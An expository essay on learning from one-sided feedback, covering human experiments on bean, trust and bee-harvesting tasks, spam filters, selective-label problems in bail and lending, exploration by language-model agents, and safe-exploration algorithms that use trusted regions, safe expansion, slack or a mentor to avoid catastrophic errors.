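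During the game, 88 students learned to avoid the bad beans, but they ate no more of the good ones at the end than at the start. In a test afterwards, they correctly classified 77% of the bad beans but only 61% of the good ones.

Fazio and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 208 students, to test whether the gap arose because bad experiences are more memorable. After each refusal, they told about half the students what the bean would have done. These students classified good and bad beans equally well, but the gap remained large among those who saw results only after accepting a bean. If memory for bad outcomes had caused the gap, it should have appeared in both groups.

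Full feedback didn't remove all of the pessimism, however. The test also included beans the players had never seen. Across both groups, players called about 57% of these bad, and the kind of feedback made no significant difference. Some of the pessimism therefore came from how people generalize rather than from missing labels.

In another experiment, 75 students read a tip, supposedly from an earlier player, about whether round beans with few speckles were good or bad. Some of the tips were false. Students falsely told that the beans were good tried them and learned from the results. By the fourth such bean, they were refusing as often as students correctly told that the beans were bad. Students falsely told that the beans were bad mostly kept refusing them through all 15 appearances. In an earlier version with a milder tip, only about half of the students followed it at first, but those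 who did showed the same pattern.

The effect doesn't depend on human emotions. In *Connectionist Simulation of Attitude Learning*, Eiser, Fazio and colleagues (2003) studied the same asymmetry in a small neural network that learned to separate good inputs from bad ones.

### Strangers with money

*Why So Cynical?* (Fetchenhauer and Dunning, 2010) studied how people judge strangers. According to Jeremy Dean's *The Trust Gap*, 120 participants watched 56 short videos of other people and decided whether to risk €7.50 on each person. If a participant handed over the money, the pot could grow to €30, which a trustworthy partner would share equally. Participants thought 52% of the people were trustworthy, but 80% were.

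Some participants learned after every decision what the other person had done, even if they had refused to trust that person. Their estimate rose to 71%, and they handed over the money about 70% of the time. Full feedback reduced the gap from 28 percentage points to 9. Participants who got no feedback, or got it only after trusting someone, remained more cynical.

Trusting a randomly chosen person in the videos would have given participants an 80% chance of getting €15 back, or €12 on average, so each refusal lost them an average of €4.50. The experiment shows that participants became much less cynical when they could get feedback about people they had refused to trust. It doesn't show where their cynicism came from, since they may have arrived with it.

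### Bees and simple rules

A learner can also be trapped by a rule that is nearly right. Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, define a *learning trap* as a false belief that persists even after extensive experience. In their task, the player is a beekeeper who decides whether to harvest honey from each bee. A friendly bee gives one point, a dangerous one takes away three, and avoiding a bee gives nothing.

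The bees differ in four features, such as the number of legs and the pattern on the body, and two of these determine which bees are dangerous. Suppose a bee is dangerous only if it has six legs and a spotted body. The possible strategies then earn the following from each set of 16 bees:

| Strategy | Friendly bees harvested | Dangerous bees harvested | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest every bee | 12 | 4 | 0 |
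| Avoid every six-legged bee | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Avoid only six-legged spotted bees | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The second strategy is the trap. A player who follows it never loses points, and so never sees evidence against it, but misses a third of the friendly bees.

In *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?*, Li, Gureckis and Hayes (2021) report that fewer than a quarter of Rich and Gureckis's players learned the full rule when they saw results only after harvesting, while most players with full feedback learned it. FORRT's database of repeated experiments lists two successful replications of *The limits of learning*. In one, the difference between the two kinds of feedback was 0.46 standard deviations, compared with 0.60 in the original.

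Early experience can make the trap more likely. Liu, Newell and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of Learning Traps*, ran a version with three features and 456 players. Some players first saw bees in a misleading order that made one feature appear to be enough. Others saw every type of friendly bee before the first dangerous one. After 96 bees, these shares of players were following a one-feature rule:

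| Order of the first bees | Label only after harvesting | Label after every bee |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 21.3% | 5.3% |
| Misleading | 42.7% | 8% |
| All friendly types first | 28.9% | 3.7% |

The misleading order doubled the number of trapped players when they saw labels only after harvesting, but it made little difference with full feedback. Showing all the friendly types first didn't help as intended. In that group, 22 of 76 players fell into the trap, compared with 16 of 75 who saw a random order.

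Li, Gureckis and Hayes also reversed the payoffs, so that three quarters of the bees were dangerous and took away one point, while friendly ones gave three. Among players who saw labels only after harvesting, the odds of learning the full rule instead of a one-feature rule were about eight times higher than in the original game. The researchers suggest that frequent losses make people pay closer attention to the features. The theory of apple tasting offers another explanation. In the original game, a player with a one-feature rule wrongly avoids four friendly bees in every 16 and never sees their labels. In the reversed game, such a player harvests four dangerous bees in every 16 instead, and so sees every error.

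In *Decision rule inference limits social escape from learning traps* (Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis, 2025), trapped players watched a partner who was using the best rule. A significant number escaped, but most didn't, mainly because it was hard to work out the partner's rule from the partner's choices. For example, a player who sees someone harvest a six-legged bee must still work out why that bee was worth harvesting and others weren't.

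### A filter that can only become stricter

In *Practical learning from one-sided feedback* (2007), Sculley studied spam filters that get labels only for the messages they deliver. Sculley warned that this feedback can severely impair simple learners such as the *perceptron*, which changes its rule only after a mistake.

A perceptron for spam can give each word a weight and deliver a message if the weights of its words add up to more than zero. If it delivers spam, it lowers the weight of every word in the message by 1. If it refuses a genuine message, it should raise those weights, but it gets no feedback on messages it refuses, so the weights can only fall. Suppose "invoice" starts with a weight of 2. After three spam messages containing the word reach the inbox, its weight is −1. A genuine message whose only familiar word is "invoice" will now go to the spam folder, and so will every later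 message like it.

The random-trial conversion is one remedy, but Sculley found that in practice it may use more labels than necessary. Two other methods, one of them a form of active learning, could do significantly better, even when one kind of message was rare.

The other, to Sculley's surprise, was an unmodified *margin-based* learner. Such a learner adjusts its weights after mistakes and also when it was right by only a small amount. If a genuine message barely reaches the inbox, the learner raises the weights of the message's words, so they can recover from earlier reductions. This works for messages near the boundary, but a type of genuine message that scores far below zero still never gets delivered. The good experimental results don't guarantee that a filter will discover it.

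### Courts and banks

A spam filter has the information behind its own refusals, but a program that learns from records of people's decisions may lack information those people saw. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) named this the *selective labels problem* and studied it in decisions such as whether to release a defendant before trial.

In these cases the missing labels can make a learner underestimate risk. Suppose a judge sees 100 young defendants and releases the 30 who seem calm and have family in court. Three of the 30 commit another crime. Of the 70 kept in custody, 35 would have done so if released. The court's records contain each defendant's age but nothing about demeanour or family, so a program trained on them would estimate the risk for young defendants at 10%, when the true figure is 38%. If the program then replaced the judge, it might release people whom the judge had good reason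 to detain.

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a way to evaluate such a program without the missing labels, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose the most lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants. To test a program that would release 800, a researcher removes the 100 released defendants to whom the program gives the highest risk scores, counts the crimes committed by the remaining 800, and compares the result with the record of judges who release 80% of their defendants. The comparison is fair only if the judges have similar defendants, as they would if the court assigned cases at random. The method can't evaluate a program more lenient than the most lenient judge, because there is no record of what the extra defendants would do if released.

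Pacchiano and colleagues (2021) studied lending with one-sided feedback, which they call the *bank loan problem*. In their method, when the bank's model would refuse someone, the bank adds an imaginary record in which that person repays, then retrains the model. If the retrained model predicts repayment, the bank lends.

The imaginary record matters most when the bank has little evidence. Suppose a bank lends when it estimates the chance of repayment at more than 50%. If it has made two loans to similar people and one repaid, the imaginary repayment raises the estimate from 50% to 67%, and the bank lends. If it has made 100 such loans and 45 repaid, the estimate rises only from 45% to 45.5%, and the bank still refuses. The method therefore stops testing a group once enough real defaults have accumulated, and the bank bears the losses from those defaults.

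### Do language models explore too little?

Language models now make choices of this kind as agents, programs that act repeatedly and respond to the results. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a task from psychology to test whether models would develop new social biases. The models did so even though the groups were artificial, so the biases can't simply have been copied from human writing. The hot stove effect could explain this, because a model that keeps choosing members of a group that did well at first learns little about the other groups. Wu and colleagues argue that removing a model's existing biases is therefore not enough.

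*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2026) investigated why language-model agents explore poorly. A greedy agent behaves like the diner who never returns to restaurant B. The agents also fail to act on knowledge they already have, which Schmied and colleagues call a "knowing-doing gap". Newer models may explore better.

Language models seem to use feedback about options they didn't choose. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) compared people and models that chose repeatedly between two options. In two tasks without rare outcomes, both people and models chose an option more often after it had produced a gain than after a loss, whether or not they had chosen it in that round.

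These experiments involve choosing among several options rather than accepting or avoiding one item at a time, so the bee game would be a more direct test. A researcher could run it on the same model with full feedback and with labels only after harvesting, and compare how often the model settles on a one-feature rule. The features should be new, since the published game may be in the model's training data.

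### Caution or error?

Avoiding something good isn't necessarily a mistake, as in the example of the forager whose fear of poisoning is strong enough. Psychologie Aktuell's *If only we knew how trustworthy we are* reports the argument that people underestimate strangers because misplaced trust does a lot of harm, so it is "better safe than sorry".

This argument justifies refusing to trust people, but it doesn't require a low estimate of their trustworthiness. Someone who considers a betrayal ten times as bad as a missed gain should refuse to trust a stranger even if they believe, correctly, that the stranger is 80% likely to be trustworthy. But Fetchenhauer and Dunning's participants underestimated how trustworthy others were, even when they could earn money by being accurate.

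But someone can reason well and still hold a false belief. Denrell shows that most learners underestimate an option even if they update their beliefs correctly by Bayes' rule. A diner who has had two bad meals at a restaurant may underestimate it and still have drawn the right conclusion from those meals.

A refusal should be judged by whether another trial was worth the risk, given what the learner knew. We can calculate this for the bee game. In the misleading order that Liu and colleagues used, players first see one type of friendly bee after 18 other bees, and it appears 28 times in all. Harvesting the first one loses three points if the type is dangerous, but if it is friendly, the player can gain a point from each of the 28. So a player who knew the length of the game should have tried it unless the chance of it being friendly was below 3/31, or about 10%.

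Players had never seen this combination of features, and the instructions had told them that combinations could matter, so it is hard to see how they could have been 90% sure that the bee was dangerous. The 43% who ended with a one-feature rule therefore look more mistaken than cautious. But players who mostly used a one-feature rule finished only about 25 points behind those who mostly used the full rule, and each point was worth a penny. Some may reasonably have decided that the extra money wasn't worth the effort.

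Researchers can also change the stakes and see whether people respond. In a study by Fazio and colleagues, one group of players gained 10 points for accepting a good bean and lost 2 for accepting a bad one. A second group gained 2 and lost 10. To maximize points on the next bean alone, the first group should have accepted any bean with more than a 17% chance of being good, and the second only beans above 83%. The first group accepted 73% of beans and the second 63%. The difference is in the expected direction but small. The second group may have accepted doubtful beans to learn about them, or both groups may have given too little weight to the stakes.

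Changing the length of the game would help separate these explanations. A rational learner should try fewer unfamiliar items as the end approaches. It should also accept a free label whenever the label might change a later decision. The danger of trying items can't explain why someone turns down such a label.

Whether a learner should explore also depends on its goal. Liquin and Gopnik (2022) found that children explored more than adults in a similar approach-or-avoid task and learned more about it. The adults were too cautious if the goal was to understand the task, but extra exploration can still be a mistake when the goal is to collect points.

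A lender could test its refusals most directly by lending to a random sample of the applicants it normally refuses. The lender from the earlier example, which earns 500 dollars on a repaid loan and loses 10,000 on a default, needs about 95% of loans to be repaid to break even. If 97% of the sample repay, the lender is too strict, and refusing 10,000 such applicants a year costs it about 1.85 million dollars in lost profit. If only 80% repay, the refusals are right on average, though some groups of refused applicants might still be good borrowers.

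A lender would need to make about 400 loans to distinguish a 97% repayment rate from 95%. If the true rate is 80%, it would lose an average of $1,600 per loan, or $640,000 in total, to learn that it was right to be cautious.

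## Learning where danger lies without running into it

A lender can check whether its refusals are right by making a few hundred risky loans, because it can survive losing $640,000, but a forager who tested death caps that way could die. To identify dangerous actions without being harmed by them, a learner needs information that plain apple tasting doesn't provide. It might know that similar items have similar payoffs, or that one of its policies is safer than it needs to be. It might also see how close each action came to causing harm, or have a mentor to ask.

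### When one act can lose any amount

Liaw and Plaut rely on similarity between items. In their problem, refusing gives 0 points, while acting gives at most 1 point but may lose any number. The agent describes each item by *n* numbers, so it can measure the distance between any two. It sees the payoff only when it acts, and with random noise added. It knows one *familiar item* on which acting is beneficial, and that the payoff changes by at most *L* points per unit of distance. Acting on an item at distance *d* from the familiar item therefore loses less than *Ld* points.

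This would be a poor assumption for a forager who measured distance by appearance, since some deadly mushrooms look much like edible ones. The measurements have to include features that distinguish the two.

Standard bandit algorithms begin by trying every action once. Liaw and Plaut prove that in this setting, always acting on the first item can lead to infinite expected regret. Suppose L is 1 and acting pays 1 minus the item's distance. The first item is at distance 2 with probability 1/2, distance 4 with probability 1/4, distance 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Acting on it at those distances loses 1, 3 and 7 points, and so on. Multiplied by their probabilities, these losses add 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on to the expected loss, which is therefore infinite.

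The same proof works for any distribution of items whose average distance is infinite. Refusing the first hundred items doesn't help, because the next one is just as dangerous. Acting with a probability of 1% doesn't help either, since 1% of an infinite loss is still infinite. This rules out random trials that ignore what the item looks like, such as those in the random-trial conversion.

No agent, however cautious, can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T if every item is at distance T from the familiar one, as the earlier example with two indistinguishable cases showed.

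### A trusted region

Between these extremes, some items are close enough to test. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm works as follows:

1. The agent draws a *trusted region* of radius ln T around the familiar item and refuses everything outside it.
2. It divides the region into cubic cells with sides of length T^(−1/(*n*+2)).
3. It acts on every item in a cell until the average payoff there is clearly negative, even after allowing for noise and for differences within the cell. From then on, it refuses every item in that cell.

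For a million rounds and one feature, the region extends 13.8 units in each direction and contains about 2,800 cells of width 0.01. The allowance for noise shrinks with the square root of the number of acts, so the agent needs few acts to recognize a very harmful cell. If L is 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the average payoffs come out as expected, it stops after this many:

| Distance from familiar item | Points lost per act | Acts before the agent stops | Total loss |
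|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 115 | 115 |
| 5 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| 13 | 12 | 1 | 12 |

The agent therefore makes harmful trials. Inside the region, it assumes every untested cell is worth trying, so it learns, unlike the learner that acts only when certain. But it avoids very large losses. In this example, none of its acts loses more than about 14 points, while an act far outside the region could lose more than the agent could earn back in a million rounds.

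### How fast the regret grows

The size of the cells balances two losses. If the cells have sides of length *w*, there are about 1/*w*ⁿ of them, and the agent can lose up to about 1/*w* points detecting that one is harmful, ignoring logarithms, for a total of 1/*w*^(*n*+1). But the agent may never detect cells where it loses less than about *w* points per act, and it can lose up to *w*T points in them over the whole game. The two totals are equal when *w* is T^(−1/(*n*+2)), and each is then T^((*n*+1)/(*n*+2)).

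The exponent is 2/3 for one feature and 11/12 for ten. Over a million rounds, that gives 10,000 points for one feature and about 316,000 for ten. But Liaw and Plaut's bound also contains a factor of (ln T)^(*n*+1). An agent that never acts loses at most T points, and ignoring constants, the bound is lower than T only after about 25 million rounds with one feature and about 10^390 with ten.

With ten features and a million rounds, the trusted region has about 65 quadrillion cells. Unless the items cluster in a small number of them, almost every item falls in a cell the agent has never tested, so the agent acts on nearly everything in the region and learns little about where to stop. Liaw and Plaut say the guarantee is most meaningful when there are few features.

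A second term in the bound covers the items outside the region, which the agent refuses even if acting on them would have been good. This term equals T times the probability that an item falls outside. If the share of items beyond distance *r* is e^(−*r*), the agent expects to meet only one such item, however long the game lasts. In the example with distances 2, 4, 8 and so on, one item in eight falls outside when T is a million, so the agent could miss out on 125,000 points. When T is a trillion, the share is still one in sixteen. For any fixed distribution the share falls towards zero, so the regret eventually grows more slowly than T.

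Liaw and Plaut ran simulations with one feature and up to 500,000 rounds, comparing their cautious agent with a standard algorithm that explores without caution. Distant items were either very rare or fairly common, and acting earned either 1 point every time or 1 minus the distance. The cautious agent did well in all four combinations. The standard algorithm did well in three, but did terribly when distant items were both harmful and fairly common.

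### What the trusted region takes for granted

The algorithm requires L, the amount of noise and the number of rounds as inputs. It can replace the number of rounds with a low guess that it keeps doubling, as Chase and Mehalel's learner does. Liaw and Plaut leave open how to do without L or the amount of noise. If L is actually 1,000 rather than 1, a single act inside the same region can lose nearly 14,000 points.

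The guarantee also requires each item to be an independent draw from one fixed distribution. A forager that walks from one kind of forest into another breaks this condition, and almost all the mushrooms it meets may eventually fall outside the trusted region.

Liaw and Plaut also point out a limit that matters more for a forager, which is that no error in their model is irreparable for every number of rounds T. Losing 1,000 points is ruinous over 1,000 rounds but hardly matters over a billion. The trusted region grows with T, and an item at distance 20 falls inside it once T passes about 485 million. That makes sense for an agent that can earn back what it loses, but not for a forager that could die from an error.

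The agent also ignores some of its evidence. If acting is good in one cell, it can't be very bad in the cells next to it. Liaw and Plaut suggest that the agent could use this to extend the trusted region.

### Expanding from a known safe point

An older algorithm, SafeOpt, already expands in this way. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) designed it in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* for a learner that repeatedly chooses a setting and sees its numerical score. The score of every setting it tries must meet a safety threshold. One application was electrical stimulation of the spinal cord to help patients recover from injuries, where some patterns could be painful.

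The learner starts with at least one setting known to be safe and a limit L on how fast the score can change. If a setting scores *m* points above the threshold, every setting within a distance of *m*/L must also be safe.

Suppose a clinic scores how well patients tolerate a drug, and any score below 5 is unsafe. The true score is 10 minus a quarter of the dose in milligrams, so doses above 20 mg are unsafe. The clinic doesn't know this, but it knows that 4 mg is safe and that the score changes by at most 0.5 per milligram. If it always tries the highest dose it has shown to be safe, and the scores contain no noise, it proceeds like this:

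| Dose tried (mg) | Score | Margin above 5 | Highest dose now known to be safe (mg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 4 | 12 |
| 12 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 16 | 6 | 1 | 18 |
| 18 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 19 |

Each step halves the remaining distance to 20 mg, and no patient gets an unsafe dose. The clinic that raised the dose until one proved toxic had to harm a patient to find the same limit.

The clinic can learn about doses it hasn't tried because the score shows the margin of safety, which a yes-or-no label doesn't. If the clinic learns only that 4 mg is safe, the score there could be 9 or exactly 5. If it is exactly 5, a dose of 4.1 mg may already be unsafe, so the label doesn't show that any other dose is safe.

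The limit L is just as important. If the clinic wrongly believed that the score changes by at most 0.2 per milligram, it would conclude from the first margin of 4 points that every dose up to 24 mg was safe, and its second patient could then get a dose that scores 4.

Real scores are noisy, so SafeOpt keeps a range of plausible values for each setting and calculates the margin from the bottom of the range. In each round, it looks at the safe settings that might be the best or might show further settings to be safe, and tries the one with the widest range. Sui and colleagues prove that, with a high probability that the user chooses, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe setting and eventually finds nearly the best setting that it can reach safely.

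That may not be the best setting overall. If doses between 20 and 30 mg are harmful but 35 mg works very well, the clinic will never discover this, because the margins at the doses it can safely test don't extend past the harmful range. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, a 2025 successor to SafeOpt, has the same restriction.

### Safe expansion in practice

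The guarantee holds only if the range of plausible values is wide enough. The theoretical ranges are often so wide that the learner can't show that any new setting is safe, so programmers have usually replaced them with a fixed multiple of the estimated uncertainty, such as two, three or four standard deviations. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, showed that such rules of thumb void the guarantee. In their test on one artificial function, 2,862 of 10,000 runs tried at least one unsafe setting.

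Fiedler and colleagues replaced the rules of thumb with ranges that the learner can calculate from its data. Calculating them still requires a limit on a measure of the function's complexity, which users can rarely know. The researchers therefore also designed a version whose safety depends on L instead. L has a clearer meaning, but the learner can't estimate it by experiment without risking unsafe actions.

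*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) still assumes that the learner knows at least one safe setting before it begins. Engineers can often supply one for a machine. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) note in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* that a model of the system can be used to choose the first setting, after which a safe method can take over. A forager in an unfamiliar country may not know any safe option to start from.

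If the learner moves around, a place can be safe to enter but impossible to leave. A robot might drive down a slope that it can't climb again. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) therefore adds two conditions to safe expansion. The learner must be able to reach the new place safely, and to return from it to the places it already knew to be safe.

Some unsafe trials need less caution. Fiedler and colleagues point out that if a robot's crash wastes a run but does no damage, a method that accepts a few crashes can explore more boldly and find better settings.

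### A safe policy with slack

A learner can also explore if it knows a policy that does less harm than the limit allows. The difference between the limit and that policy's harm is called *slack*. Suppose a clinic must keep the expected harm to each patient at or below 5 units, and its standard treatment causes 3, which leaves a slack of 2. An untested treatment could cause up to 100. If the clinic gives it to a randomly chosen fraction *p* of patients, the expected harm is at most 3(1 − *p*) + 100*p*, which stays within the limit as long as *p* is no more than about 2.1%.

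| Harm from standard treatment | Slack | Worst harm from untested treatment | Share of patients who can try it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 100 | 2.1% |
| 4.8 | 0.2 | 100 | 0.21% |
| 3 | 2 | 10,000 | 0.02% |
| 5 | 0 | 100 | none |

With a tenth of the slack, the clinic needs about ten times as many patients to collect the same evidence. Liaw and Plaut report the same pattern in research on such methods, where the bounds typically grow in inverse proportion to the slack. They add that these methods generally need a known amount of slack and a limit on the harm a single step can do. If the harm has no limit, no fraction of patients is small enough to be safe, so their own agent relies on similarity instead.

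A learner with slack can still run into danger, because only the expected harm stays within the limit. A patient who gets the untested treatment may suffer the full 100 units. That may be acceptable for mild side effects, but a forager with slack in its risk of death can die on its first trial.

Bennett and colleagues also assume a known safe policy, but their learner doesn't need slack because it gets its labels from a person rather than by trying unsafe actions.

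### Asking a mentor

A forager that survives a meal doesn't learn whether the risk was zero or 5%. Plaut and colleagues study a problem with the same limitation. An action's payoff is its probability of avoiding catastrophe (irreparable harm), and the learner never sees any payoffs. It learns only by asking a mentor, who shows what they would do with the current item.

The learner's chance of getting through the game is the product of its payoffs, so a low average risk isn't enough, as with the forager that a harmful trial could kill. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the learner's total risk beyond the mentor's to approach zero as T grows. The learner must also become self-sufficient. It isn't penalized for each question, unlike a spam filter that asks its user for labels, but the number of questions must grow more slowly than T.

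The learner relies on *local generalization* to use an answer more than once. If it copies what the mentor did with a similar item, the payoff differs from the payoff of the mentor's choice for the current item by at most L times the distance between the two items. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, if ignoring a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is safe, ignoring a similar 3.1 mm spot is probably safe too. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, a suitable measure of distance must treat the two spots as far apart.

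### Why a few questions can be too few

Even with local generalization, a learner that rarely asks can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues prove this with items drawn at random from the numbers between 0 and 1. An adversary divides this range into many sections and chooses separately for each one which of two actions is right. The right action is always safe, while the wrong one is riskiest in the middle of the section and safe at its edges, so the risk never changes faster than L allows. An answer about one section doesn't help the learner with the others.

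Suppose L is 1 and the learner asks 10,000 questions in a million rounds. The adversary uses 100,000 sections, so the learner has answers for at most a tenth of them. It has to guess in the rest, and about half of its guesses are wrong. Each wrong action has an average risk of 1 in 400,000, so about 450,000 of them reduce the learner's chance of survival to about 32%. If the number of questions grows as T^(2/3), the learner asks 100 million questions in a trillion rounds and its chance of survival is about four in a million, while a mentor acting alone would be certain to survive.

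Smaller sections would make each mistake less risky, while larger ones would let the learner ask about a larger share of them. The adversary picks a number of sections between the number of questions and the number of rounds, so the learner never asks about most sections and the risks still add up.

### When a few questions are enough

In that example, the mentor could be following any of an enormous number of rules. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by assuming that the learner knows a class of rules that contains the mentor's and has finite Littlestone dimension. Finite VC dimension is enough if the items are partly random, so that an adversary can't concentrate them on a few points. Under either condition, together with local generalization, the total extra risk and the share of rounds in which the learner asks a question both approach zero.

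The learner gives each rule a weight, as EXP4.AT does. It asks the mentor questions at random times and updates the weights after those questions. In each round, it picks a rule according to the weights, then looks for a nearby item that it has already asked about and for which the mentor chose the action the rule now recommends. If it finds one, it follows the rule. Otherwise, it asks the mentor.

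The weights limit how often the learner departs from what the mentor would do, and the check limits the harm from each departure. For example, with one feature and a million rounds, the learner asks at random in 10% of rounds, and "nearby" means within 0.0001. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the learner makes about 100 wrong choices, each adding a risk of at most about 0.0001, so the total extra risk is at most about 1%.

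More features make this much harder, because the learner needs answers spread over a larger space. On the same rough scale:

| Features | Total extra risk shrinks like | Questions grow like | Share of rounds with questions, T = 1 million | T = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(−1/3) | T^(5/6) | 10% | 3% |
| 10 | T^(−1/21) | T^(41/42) | 72% | 61% |

With ten features, the learner does become self-sufficient eventually, but its mentor would hardly notice the difference over a billion rounds.

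### Environments with no way back

That learner's only goal is to avoid catastrophe, which it could sometimes achieve by doing nothing useful. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* extends the result to an agent that must also earn reward. The agent's actions determine which situations it meets next, it cannot return from some of them, and nobody resets it after an error.

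Regret here is the difference between the agent's total reward and what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. In the Heaven or Hell problem, this agent avoids the gamble by asking the mentor before its first step.

Both the regret and the number of questions grow at most like T^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)), up to logarithmic factors. The exponent is 3/4 for one feature and 21/22 for ten. The proof builds on the result about catastrophes. The total probability that the agent's errors divert it from the mentor's path is about T^(−1/(2*n*+2)), and the agent can lose at most about T points if that happens. With one feature and 10,000 rounds, the agent has about a 10% chance of losing up to 10,000 points, so its expected loss is at most about 1,000. It also asks roughly 1,000 questions.

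The result requires the agent to know the class that contains the mentor's rule and to measure distances perfectly. In practice, the agent would have to recognize every unfamiliar situation, which is a major open problem in machine learning. If it mistakes a new situation for a familiar one, it doesn't ask the mentor, and the guarantee no longer limits the harm. According to the paper, the algorithm also isn't ready for practical use, partly because it needs so much computation. Giving the agent recorded examples at the start could greatly reduce the number of questions it asks.

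### If the mentor is wrong or away

These guarantees don't require a perfect mentor, but they ensure only that the learner will do nearly as well as the mentor. If each of the mentor's choices has a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, a learner that copies the mentor perfectly has zero regret but only about a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000 rounds. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes uses of AI need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, perhaps people should avoid the application.

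A mentor can also be confidently wrong. Someone who learned to pick mushrooms in another country might teach a forager to eat a deadly look-alike. The learner would copy the error and, because it never sees payoffs, would have no evidence that the mentor was wrong. Both results also assume that the mentor always responds to the same item in the same way, so the guarantee doesn't cover a mentor who sometimes presses the wrong button by accident.

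An agent that sees its rewards can do better than a mediocre mentor. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* describes a 2019 result by Kosoy in which the agent approaches the best possible reward even though its mentor doesn't. The mentor must take only safe actions and must have some chance of taking the best one. The agent learns from the mentor which actions are safe, then works out for itself which of them is best. The result assumes finitely many situations and finitely many hypotheses about the environment.

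If the mentor is away and refusing is safe, the learner can refuse unfamiliar items until the mentor returns. Liaw and Plaut developed their agent partly for times when the mentor is away, and for systems too numerous for each to have a human supervisor. Waiting doesn't help a robot surgeon in the middle of an operation, because stopping may be as dangerous as continuing.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* suggests studying how a learner that will never have a mentor could learn from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic. Someone who recovers from serious food poisoning may be more careful about food afterwards. A forager could learn this way if slightly toxic mushrooms gave warning of deadly ones, but not if the first bad mushroom it ate was a death cap.
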